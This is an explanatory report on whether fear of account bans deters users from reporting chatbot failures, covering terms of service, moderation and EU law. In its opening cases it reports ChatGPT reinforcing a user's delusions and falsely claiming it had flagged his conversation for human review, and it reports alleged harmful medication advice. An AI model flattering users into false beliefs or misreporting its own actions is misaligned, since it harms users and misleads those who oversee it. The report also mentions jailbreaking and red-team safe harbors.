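# Account bans and the reporting of AI failures by users

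## What a user risks by reporting an AI failure

The companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok can suspend or close a user's account when they believe the user has broken their rules. They also rely partly on users to find out when a chatbot has done harm, because outsiders cannot see most conversations. A user's only good evidence of a failure is usually the conversation itself, which may also contain something the rules forbid. How much the power to ban keeps people from reporting failures depends on contracts and moderation software as much as on AI. Older systems for reporting problems with drugs and cars offer some guidance.

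Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for everyday questions for a couple of years when he asked it about pi in May 2025 (Michigan Public, 2026). The discussion drifted into the nature of mathematics and reality. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reported that it ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. ChatGPT's replies encouraged Brooks to believe that he had found a formula of limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. He held these beliefs for about three weeks before he broke free of them with help from Google's chatbot Gemini.

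Brooks then tried to report it. ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the whole conversation, that ChatGPT had no such ability. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts. Adler found that most of the answers were generic or irrelevant, such as advice on personalization settings. Nolan's article mentions no penalty against Brooks, but anyone in his position has to decide whether to send the transcript to the company that can close their account.

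A chatbot runs on the company's own computers, so the company holds the record of the conversation, knows which account it came from and can end access at once. By contrast, someone whose toaster catches fire can keep the remains as evidence and complain through the shop without giving a name, and the manufacturer can't disable their other appliances. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out that prominent models, unlike search engines, require an account, and that their outputs, unlike many social media posts, are not visible to the public. Both facts give the developer more control over who can examine the product. A report can also give the company access to the user's side of the exchange. Under *How can I report harmful or illegal content*, a help page from the French developer Mistral AI, anyone who reports content grants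 the company the right to access the input as well as the output.

### Basic terms

The *terms of service* are the contract between a company and the user of its product. The *usage policy* is the part that lists forbidden uses, and companies enforce it with warnings, limits and bans. A *suspension* shuts the user out temporarily, while *account termination* is permanent. A *false positive* occurs when a company flags a legitimate user or conversation as abusive.

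A *user report* is a description of harmful or faulty AI behavior that someone outside the company sends to the company, a public body, a database or the press. It is a *good-faith report* if the reporter wants the failure noticed or fixed and avoided causing harm in finding it. The reporter does not have to prove what caused the harm. Drug regulators similarly define an *adverse event* as a harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not anyone has shown that the product caused it.

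*Retaliation* is a penalty for reporting, not for breaking a rule. The distinction matters more in court than to the person who loses the account. Suppose a user submits a conversation, and a reviewer finds a forbidden request in it and closes the account. The company has punished a breach of its rules and has not retaliated, but the user may reasonably conclude that not reporting would have been safer. *Deterrence*, also called a chilling effect, is the loss of reports that people would have made if they had not feared a penalty. It can occur without retaliation or even a ban, because expecting a ban is enough. *Under-reporting* is the share of real events that never reach a reporting system for any reason, including deterrence. People also stay quiet because they do not know where to write, or because they expect the sort of answer Brooks got.

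### Three kinds of failure

How much a report exposes its sender depends mostly on what the sender typed before things went wrong.

Many failures arise in ordinary use. Brooks, for example, asked about pi. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a family alleges that ChatGPT coached a woman to cut back the epilepsy medication her doctor had prescribed, and that she died. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) is an interview study of 20 people who use AI companions. The harm that came up most often was sexual, violent or otherwise distressing content that the user had neither started nor wanted. One participant was using a companion to work through emotions when it began to produce fetish material. Support staff and tricks from Reddit forums failed to stop it, and the participant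 deleted the companion after two or three weeks.

People in this position have generally broken no rule, and companies ask to hear from them. Anthropic, for example, invites users in its *Usage Policy* to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs by email or with a thumbs-down button. The remaining risk is that the company will not believe them. When another participant in the study by Eom and colleagues complained about the companion app Replika, a moderator replied with a "wall of legalese" and suggested that the participant had probably attempted a *jailbreak*, a prompt worded to defeat a model's safeguards.

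Other failures follow a borderline request, one that comes close to breaking the rules but has a legitimate purpose. Companies find it hard to decide which of these requests to allow, as one security researcher's case shows. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how he used OpenAI's tools to reverse engineer his own 2025 Samsung television, or work out how its software functions. In October 2026 OpenAI closed his account, which held about $500 of credit, for "Cyber Abuse". Eleven days later the company restored the account, wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" it, and apologized. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon said that the company's coding tool had never barred reverse engineering and that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the boundary is so hard to draw. The man had not reported an AI failure, but if he had met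 one during this work, his evidence would have been the same material that triggered the ban.

The most important borderline cases probably involve people in distress. Anthropic's policy prohibits "soliciting methods" of suicide or self-harm, as well as requesting methods of food restriction. If someone in a crisis asks for such methods and receives a dangerous answer, the transcript shows a grave failure by the chatbot and, on a literal reading of the policy, a prohibited request by the user. Anthropic may well never penalize such a person, and its policy states that running into a blocked answer does not by itself indicate a violation. But the user has to guess whether reporting the conversation could lead to a penalty, even though few conversations are more important for a company to see.

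Finally, some users try to provoke a failure by jailbreaking the model or giving it a long series of hostile prompts. The test itself usually breaks the provider's rules. Anthropic forbids users to bypass its guardrails intentionally, including by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", unless they have its prior authorization. A user who does this without permission and reports the result also gives the company evidence of their own violation.

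Users who deliberately provoke an AI failure can have very different motives. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a South Carolina man for breaching its terms of service. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the allegation that he had designed prompts to get past the safeguards of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and generate child sexual abuse material. Police had already arrested him on charges of sexually exploiting minors. A researcher testing those safeguards might use similar wording, but good intentions may be no defense in this area. Longpre and colleagues warned that knowingly prompting a model for some kinds of content can be a crime, whatever the purpose.

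A user is therefore more likely to have broken a rule the more they did to cause the failure. The chance is slight in ordinary use, hard to judge after a borderline request, and close to certain when someone has jailbroken a model without permission. A company cannot always tell from a single transcript which of these cases applies.

### Who reports, and what they can lose

An ordinary user who is banned can lose saved work and prepaid money as well as access to a chatbot. In *Help! Banned (API + everything)*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user described losing more than two years of conversations and prepaid credits, and staying locked out even after OpenAI had recognized its error. *My account was permanently deactivated after a single blocked search*, on the same forum, describes a user who had asked about a widely reported criminal case, accepted the refusal and moved on. The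 lost account held hundreds of conversations and owned the workspace that the user's colleagues used. Both posts give only the user's side, and neither user was reporting a failure. They are evidence of what a user can lose in a ban, but not of how often a report leads to one.

A user attached to an AI companion also risks losing the companion. Eom and colleagues interviewed one user who spent a stressful week trying to recover a companion after a model update and remained wary of deletion. A few participants had tried to report harm and said they were met with blame or silence. One said that a lead developer on a user forum suggested that people who complained must have prompted the behavior themselves, and that the company deleted negative posts and blocked even people asking in good faith. The researchers recruited volunteers from Reddit communities and did not independently verify what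 they said, so the interviews show that some users see reporting this way, but not how many.

**Independent researchers** test models from outside the company and are much more likely than other users to provoke failures on purpose. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney, an image generator, suspending the most. An artist who had investigated what he called Midjourney's plagiarism problem lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Since researchers often need the same account for their other work, one contested test can halt several projects. They also risk being sued, because US law allows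 civil suits over unauthorized access to a computer.

The same paper proposed that companies make two promises to people who test or report in good faith under stated conditions. A *legal safe harbor* is a promise not to sue them, and a *technical safe harbor* is a promise not to suspend or close their accounts. A researcher needs both, since a company that has promised not to sue can still end the research by closing the account. OpenAI widened its safe harbor to cover some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper.

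An AI company's employee who reports a failure risks losing their job. Foreign staff, who make up a large part of the industry's workforce, also risk retaliation through their visa sponsorship, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026). Employees risk more than users do, but they have laws written to protect them. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* argues that the public interest justifies some interference with freedom of contract, because if an employer could fire people for disclosing wrongdoing through proper channels, others would keep quiet.

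A customer could make the same argument, but lawmakers have so far mostly not extended it to customers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects whistleblowers, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that these protections are in the state's labor code and therefore cover only employees. A state panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would add everyone who has access to a system under a written agreement. That phrase most naturally describes outside testers, but read broadly, it might include a customer who had accepted terms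 of service.

**People harmed by an AI they have no account with** don't risk a ban, but evidence is harder for them to get because the conversation is in someone else's account. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a study of 185 real-world reports, used a separate questionnaire for second-hand reports, which listed parent, sibling and romantic partner among the relationships. People who speak up may also have to give up their privacy. When a group of women sued xAI over sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) that Grok had made of them, xAI raised the question of whether they should be named. A federal judge in California let them stay pseudonymous and found their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

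Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk, falls between these groups because other people used Grok to make sexualized images of her, but she had an account on X, Musk's social network. By her account, given in an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal, she reported the images and X first answered that they broke no rule. Later it removed her premium subscription and verification mark and stopped her from earning money on the platform, which she calls retaliation. xAI's only reply to the news agency was "Legacy Media Lies". After she sued in New York, xAI sued her in Texas for breach of contract. TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images* quotes xAI's complaint, which argues that she agreed to bring any dispute in Texas when she opened an account and puts the damages at more than $75,000. *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA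 influencer and Elon Musk’s ex* (Nolan, 2026) reports her answer that the terms cannot apply to images others made of her without her consent. Her claim of retaliation remains an allegation, and her history with Musk makes her unrepresentative of the average user. But xAI's lawsuit does show that a company can use the terms of a person's account against her in court even when the harm did not come from her own use of the account.

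### Learning of failures and stopping misuse

A company's own monitoring does not replace user reports. OpenAI already had classifiers (programs that sort text automatically) that could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but according to Adler, nothing connected their output to the rest of the safety process. Outsiders learned of this gap because Brooks had access to the conversation and let someone study it.

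Bans are also useful, and companies often have to impose them before they know what a user intends. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had cut off researchers over possible bioweapons work. They had evaded its geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their requests, but the company did not know whether they were trying to make a deadly pathogen, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. If Anthropic had waited for proof, the researchers would have kept their access. And if filing a report gave users immunity from bans, anyone misusing a model would have a reason to file one.

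The central question is whether fear of losing an account keeps ordinary users from reporting harmful AI behavior and, if so, whether companies or lawmakers can remove that fear without protecting misuse. The usual proposal is a *protected reporting channel*, which users cannot be penalized for using, within stated limits. Those limits would be easy to write for someone like Brooks, but they are much harder to write for a person who asked a forbidden question in a crisis or a tester whose prompts look just like an abuser's.

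## What the terms of service let a company do

Whether a company may close the account of someone who reports a failure depends first on a contract that the company wrote and few users read. For people in the United States, the main contracts are Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since October 8, 2025; OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026; and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on October 27, 2026. SpaceXSI, which makes Grok, was formerly called xAI. OpenAI's terms had not changed by October 21, according to *AI model training data use*, a page from the contract-monitoring service ConductAtlas.

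Grok also generates images and video and offers AI companions, as Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) noted, so SpaceXSI's terms cover the kinds of product behind many complaints about deepfakes and lost companions. The terms do not cover Grok inside the social network X, which has its own.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for closing an account | It believes the user broke the terms, or the law requires it. It may end a paid subscription for any other reason. | It determines that the user broke the rules, that the law requires it, or that the use could cause risk or harm. | Much the same grounds as OpenAI, at its "sole discretion". It may also end access for no reason where the law allows. |
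| Notice of a ban | None required | None promised | None required |
| Appeal | Through its support center | Through its support team | By email |
| Refund | None after a violation; partial if it ends a subscription for another reason | None unless the law requires it | None unless the law requires it |
| Saved data | It may delete the data | It may delete the account | It may delete the account |
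| Disputes | Courts in San Francisco | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | Courts in two Texas counties, with arbitration as a fallback |
| Most it will pay | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Fees paid or $100, whichever is more, with exceptions for serious misconduct |

None of the three companies lists reporting a failure as a reason for a ban or promises that a report will not lead to one. The decision to ban depends on the company's own judgment. Anthropic has to believe that a user broke the terms, but its usage policy lets it act on a suspicion that the user "may have violated" a rule. A ban based on an honest mistake can therefore be consistent with the contract.

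The clauses on notice and data matter most to someone who has found a failure. If a company bans that person without warning, they lose access to the conversation, and Anthropic may then delete it, so it is safer to save a copy before reporting. All three companies accept appeals, but none of their contracts sets a deadline for an answer or promises an outside reviewer.

Reporting also has contractual effects unrelated to bans. When a user clicks Claude's thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the related conversation and will use it to train models, even if the user has opted out of training. The user also agrees to *indemnify* Anthropic (cover its losses and legal costs) for claims related to "your feedback". Anthropic defines feedback to include rating an answer, so the indemnity as written covers a thumbs-down, though Anthropic probably had in mind people who submit someone else's ideas.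 OpenAI asks only businesses for an indemnity.

### Reporting a failure and testing for one

Anthropic invites users to report harmful outputs but bans them from provoking such outputs without authorization. Users can follow both rules if they report only the failures they come across. But trying to confirm a failure can mean provoking it again, which the ban prohibits without authorization.

Suppose Claude tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. Chatbots' answers vary, so one bad reply might be a fluke. A repeatable failure makes a much better report, so a user who wants the company to take the report seriously has good reason to ask again. But the second time, they are deliberately asking a question they expect to produce a harmful answer, which brings them closer to breaking the rule.

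Anthropic probably doesn't mean to forbid this. Its rule applies to people who "intentionally" bypass guardrails, and repeating a plain question is neither of the examples it gives, which are jailbreaking and *prompt injection* (slipping instructions into text that the model reads). Still, the user has to trust that a reviewer will read the rule the same way.

Asking for permission also does little to help users who find a failure by accident, because they would have needed permission beforehand. Anthropic runs programs that adjust its safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but these serve professionals with a continuing need. The policy's rule against breaking into computer systems exempts some security research, including work within an authorized *bug bounty*, a program that pays people for finding flaws, but the rule against jailbreaking has no equivalent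 exemption.

OpenAI's wording is broader. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective November 20, forbids both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". A copy of the policy printed on October 3, 2025 already contains the second ban. OpenAI does not define "unsolicited safety testing". Read literally, the phrase covers a parent who asks ChatGPT some worrying questions before letting a child use it. It might instead refer to testing other people's systems, because it appears in a list that also covers breaches of "another's system or property". The policy also allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", and it is unclear which rule governs a safety evaluation.

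SpaceXSI offers users a "Report Issue" button on the same page that forbids "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) allows only members of an official *red team* (people appointed to attack the company's product) or users with "official written consent" to get around safeguards. The earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, required only the company's "official blessing". The terms also exclude anything the company's employees or representatives tell a user, so an encouraging email from a support agent would probably not count as consent.

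Restrictions of this kind are common in the industry. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They started with Anthropic's rules, which were the most detailed, and copied each clause into a table. They then checked the other four companies' rules against it and added any clause that Anthropic lacked. Their summary lists 15 categories of restriction. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. Only four categories appeared at every company: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety, and abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails.

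The counts partly reflect the method, because the researchers drew their categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms. A long list of prohibitions is also not necessarily worse for someone reporting a failure, since specific rules are easier to follow than vague ones. The researchers had particular difficulty with Google because they found a general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI and separate terms for developers, but no clearly labeled policy for its chatbot Gemini. They described Google's rules as broad and vague. Someone who wants to test Gemini without breaking a rule first has to work out which rules apply.

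Davidson and colleagues concluded that independent research on breaching guardrails "would be prohibited despite its importance". They proposed a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. This would help a university team, but someone who has just had a disturbing conversation at home has no ethics board to provide that oversight.

Their results also reflect company policies only at the time of the study. For example, they found no specific ban at xAI or Anthropic on making intimate images of adults without consent, but both companies now have one.

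### Harm to the company as a ground for a ban

Anthropic forbids people to use its services for conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it, its users or anyone else to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". The clause most obviously applies to people who use Claude to harass or defraud others. It could also apply to a user who publishes a transcript in which Claude gives dangerous advice, because publication may damage Anthropic's reputation and the clause contains no exception for criticism or journalism.

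The user's best argument is that the clause restricts how people use the service, and writing a post about a bad answer is not a use of Claude. On this reading, only the conversation could break the rule. Anthropic could reply that the user held the conversation in order to publish it, which would be more persuasive if the user had been looking for something embarrassing. The wording does not settle which side is right.

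A user who breaks this rule could face more than the loss of an account. Users agree that any breach of the same list of prohibitions would cause Anthropic irreparable harm. They also give up the right to oppose an *injunction* (a court order to do or stop doing something) or to demand that Anthropic prove actual damage. An American court would probably hesitate to silence a critic because of a standard-form contract, but a user who received a lawyer's letter quoting the clause might not want to risk going to court.

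OpenAI's terms let it close an account if it determines that someone's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else", though they do not mention reputation. SpaceXSI's version is nearly identical. This ground is separate from breaking the rules, so a user who follows every rule can still lose the account. Companies have a good reason to include such a clause, because people will find dangerous uses that no policy covers, and a company shouldn't have to amend its rules before it can stop them.

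OpenAI's clause is broad, because almost any use "could cause risk" and harm to OpenAI could include bad publicity. Like Anthropic's clause, it refers to the person's use of the service, so a report or a news interview should not be enough by itself to justify closing an account. But a report usually includes a record of that use. If someone sends in a conversation about suicide methods, OpenAI could decide that the conversation showed a risk to the user or others and close the account, even if it had no objection to the report.

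There is no clear case of either company using its clause against someone for reporting a failure. When OpenAI banned the man who was reverse engineering his television, it gave "Cyber Abuse" as the reason. The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that this never happens, because companies do not always tell users why they acted. *Transparency and content moderation* says only that OpenAI "may notify" users of its reasons. Someone banned soon after filing a report might never learn whether the report was the reason.

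### The European versions

Users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom accept a different contract, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. ConductAtlas' *Account Termination and Suspension* dates its latest update to May 11, 2026. Under the European terms, OpenAI can ban users on the same grounds as elsewhere, including risk or harm to OpenAI, but only when "acting reasonably and objectively".

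That phrase gives a court a standard to apply. A European user can argue that no reasonable company would have seen a risk in the conversation, but the contract for American users contains no such standard. If OpenAI closed an account because a report had embarrassed it, it would have to explain to a European court what the objective risk was.

OpenAI also promises to make reasonable efforts to warn Europeans before it terminates an account, so that they can export their data. This may be more useful to someone with evidence of a failure than the standard of reasonableness. But the exceptions are broad. OpenAI need not give a warning if it would not be "appropriate", if the law forbids it, or if the company reasonably believes that continued access would cause damage. It would probably invoke the last exception exactly when a transcript looks like misuse.

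The European contract, unlike the American one, also prohibits users from misusing OpenAI's "reporting or appeals processes", for example by making "manifestly unfounded submissions". OpenAI presumably wants to deter floods of bogus complaints, and a single mistaken report is not manifestly unfounded. The rule is harder to apply to someone still experiencing a delusion like Allan Brooks's. That person might send a long series of reports that look baseless, even though the chatbot really had reinforced the delusion.

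For consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) raises the threshold from a breach to a *material* breach, meaning a serious one. To end a subscription for any other reason, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice and refund the unused part. The European version omits the clause on injunctions but keeps the one on reputational harms. Anthropic still needs only to believe that a material breach has occurred, and it can still delete the user's data afterwards.

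SpaceXSI promises Europeans that it will have a "reasonable and valid basis" for ending access. Its examples include business changes due to "policy, financial circumstances or other directional changes", which leaves the company a good deal of freedom to end access.

### Taking a company to court over a ban

A user whose appeal fails can in principle bring a legal claim, but it would rarely be worth the money. If they had paid $20 a month for a year, Anthropic's American contract would let them recover at most $120, and OpenAI's at most $240. OpenAI also excludes liability for lost data, and Anthropic disclaims liability for any suspension of access. Both contracts acknowledge that some states do not allow all of these limits, but few lawyers would take a case over a few hundred dollars.

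OpenAI's American users also agree to *arbitration*, in which a private arbitrator, instead of a judge, makes a binding decision. They can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, but someone who discovers a failure a year later will usually have missed that chance. Before arbitration, the two sides must try to settle informally for up to 60 days. Users may go to small claims court instead, and OpenAI will not seek its legal fees in arbitration unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous.

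The ban on class actions may matter more. If OpenAI closed many users' accounts after they made similar reports, they could not sue as a group, even though the shared pattern would be their best evidence of retaliation. When 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file much the same claim within 90 days, the arbitration company handles the claims in batches of up to 50. Users can ask a court for an order that protects the public, but only after arbitration ends.

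SpaceXSI's terms send disputes to the courts of Tarrant County or Wichita County, Texas. Users have one year to bring a federal claim and two years and a day to bring a claim under state law. If a court refuses to enforce the choice of Texas, the dispute goes to arbitration, and both sides must keep everything about it confidential, including its existence, unless the law requires otherwise. The arbitrator cannot grant an injunction, so probably could not order the company to restore an account. Anthropic's contract has no arbitration clause, so its users can sue in open court, though they must do so in San Francisco.

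Europeans have an easier route because they can take OpenAI or Anthropic to their local courts, although SpaceXSI directs them to Irish courts. OpenAI also tells British users that they may be able to claim for breach of contract if it violates its own terms when acting against their account.

### What the law adds

Companies cannot enforce everything they write into a contract. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids clauses in standard-form contracts that stop customers from reviewing a business or penalize them for it. The Act covers assessments of a company's products, services and conduct, so it would probably protect a public post about a chatbot's failure. If Anthropic tried to use its clause on reputational harms against such a post, the user could argue that the clause was void to that extent. A private report to the company is less clearly a review.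 The Act applies to contracts that a business uses in selling or leasing something, so it may not cover free accounts.

The Act protects speech but doesn't give anyone a right to remain a customer. If a company banned a user because of a review, a court might treat the ban as an unlawful penalty. But if the published transcript contained a jailbreak, the company could cite that as the reason for the ban.

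Under a 1993 EU directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides at the consumer's expense. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice when it has no serious grounds, and those that hinder consumers from going to court, for instance by forcing them into arbitration. These rules probably explain many of the differences between the American and European contracts. The United Kingdom's Consumer Rights Act of 2015 provides similar protections.

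This body of law can protect access to an account only indirectly. If a court strikes out the clause behind a ban, the company needs another basis for keeping the user out. It can usually find one if the user broke a reasonable rule, and it may end a contract at once on serious grounds. An ordinary user who reported an unprompted failure would therefore have a much stronger case than someone who had jailbroken the model.

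The EU's Digital Services Act deals with bans more directly. It requires online intermediaries to apply their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. Services that host users' content must give reasons when they suspend or close an account because of that content. Online platforms, which also spread the content to the public, generally must also handle complaints and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement. A company that follows these procedures can still ban a user, but it must be able to defend the ban as proportionate.

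How far the Act applies to chatbots is only partly settled. In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues thought it unclear whether the Act's rules on access to data covered language models. On August 31, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "Very Large Online Search Engine" (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

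ChatGPT's category under the DSA matters to anyone facing a ban. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explained in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users. OpenAI has to assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits, give access to data and publish transparency reports. None of these duties gives a banned user a way to recover an account. The duties to explain a ban and hear complaints fall on hosting services and online platforms, and a search engine is not automatically either of these. If someone loses an account over an ordinary chat that involved no search, their position is even less certain.

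ConductAtlas takes a more generous view and counts a statement of reasons and out-of-court redress among the Act's protections for European users. If this view is correct, OpenAI must tell banned European users why it closed their accounts.

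## How accounts are flagged, banned and restored

A contract may let a company ban anyone it believes has broken a rule, but it does not specify how the company decides that someone has. OpenAI and Anthropic have too many conversations for their staff to read, so they rely on software to find the suspicious ones. Both companies have partly described what happens next.

Consider again someone who asks ChatGPT about methods of suicide during a crisis and gets a dangerous answer.

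### From a flag to a ban

The process would probably start with an automated flag. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the company's tools, including classifiers, blocklists and *hash-matching*, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), several can run at once while the conversation continues, each built to detect one type of harm. The user may therefore see no sign of a flag.

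The chatbot's replies can also cause trouble for the user. OpenAI explains in *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* that its systems may detect "prompts or outputs" that conflict with its rules. Flagging outputs makes sense if someone has tricked ChatGPT into writing a computer virus. In the crisis example, though, the user might want to report the dangerous answer as a failure, and that same answer may count against their account.

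It is unclear whether a person would read the conversation before OpenAI acted on it. OpenAI now says only that its team "may review flagged content". It was more definite in its EU transparency report for 2024, where it wrote that findings of violations that could lead to termination "typically" resulted from manual review by trained staff. The practice may not have changed, but users can't tell from the newer wording.

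Anthropic's EU overview doesn't mention human review before a ban, and most bans probably happen without it. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would have taken about 650 people working eight hours a day, including weekends.

A user might get a warning before losing access. An automated system at OpenAI records each account's violations and sends messages about possible termination. A warning does not restrict the account, and users can appeal it. If the violations continue, OpenAI may cut off one service or close the whole account. For what it calls egregious violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, it can close the account immediately. Anthropic also warns people whose prompts it believes break its rules, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

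Neither company says in these documents how many violations lead to a ban or how long each one counts. Someone who talked about suicide on several bad nights would not know whether the company had recorded one violation, several or none.

### Blocking an answer and penalizing an account

When a company blocks an answer, the user loses one reply and can ask about something else. The company can still penalize the user's account, even if the block worked. In *My account was permanently deactivated after a single blocked search*, a user reports dropping the subject when ChatGPT refused to answer, and says OpenAI closed the account the next day for "Child Sexualization Activity".

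The user asked why a ban was necessary if ChatGPT had already blocked the search. The reason would usually be that a block prevents only one harmful answer, and the person may keep trying until a block fails. That is a good reason to ban someone who has made fifty attempts, but a poor one if the user really made only one search. OpenAI may have seen other activity that the post leaves out, but nobody outside the company can check.

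Companies have some choice between interrupting a task and banning the account. Developers who used Claude for reverse engineering complained that it cut off their tasks partway through, 凤凰网 reported. A developer who is interrupted this way still has the conversation and can complain about it. The man who was examining his own television with OpenAI's tools lost his account for eleven days.

### Notice and appeal

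OpenAI normally emails the user a notice with an appeal link. It tells people who can't open the email to use a web form, and those who never received one to contact its support chat. Anthropic requires banned users to log in to the closed account to find the appeal form, and warns that replies are taking longer than usual.

OpenAI wrote in its report for 2024 that a human agent reviewed appeals against termination. Several users doubted this in 2026 because their rejections came so quickly. The user with the blocked search received a rejection within minutes and was told that OpenAI would consider no further appeals. They had kept the appeal short, not realizing it might be their only chance. Support staff then repeatedly told them to appeal through the original link.

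In a forum thread titled *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, another user reported a rejection within ten minutes and blamed a bot. The speed alone does not prove this, because a trained reviewer can confirm an obvious violation in ten minutes. However, a reviewer could hardly assess several weeks of programming in that time.

Some rejections also seem to contain plain mistakes. *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26* says OpenAI turned down a later request because more than 180 days had passed. If the date in the title is right, the 180 days would not end until late December.

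Users who keep appealing risk a penalty, because OpenAI warns that misuse of its complaints process "may also result in action". The largest online platforms in the EU do impose penalties of this kind. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up their official reports for the second half of 2025. In that period the platforms issued about 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints against their own decisions, almost all of them at YouTube, but only 438 for manifestly unfounded reports of other people's content. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that issues such a suspension stops processing the person's complaints for a while, but need not close their account.

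### Reports to the police

American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports on to police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079.

Most of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploads with known images. Only 193 fell into its category for other kinds of exploitation, such as grooming and trafficking. So someone who has only typed text seems much less likely to be reported than someone who has uploaded images. OpenAI said in 2024 that when its image classifiers find a possible case, it temporarily removes the material and a human moderator checks it before reporting it. OpenAI does not promise as clearly that a human will review a case before a ban.

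Police can also request a user's data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. It received 146 such requests in the next six months. These numbers exclude cases that the company reports to the police on its own initiative, such as a threat of violence. Neither company's transparency page lists the number of these referrals, so users cannot judge how often a flagged conversation leads to one.

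### The published counts

Anthropic has published totals of bans and appeals for four half-year periods, most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The percentages below are calculated from these rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
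| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason for either increase and does not separate bans for dangerous requests from bans for other reasons, such as opening an account in a country it does not serve. The banned accounts could be mostly fake, or they could mostly belong to people who had an unusual conversation.

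OpenAI's transparency page has no comparable totals. The company publishes separate spreadsheets for the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that it counts warnings as a form of "suspension" and may count several actions against a single piece of content. The suspension figures therefore overstate the number of locked accounts.

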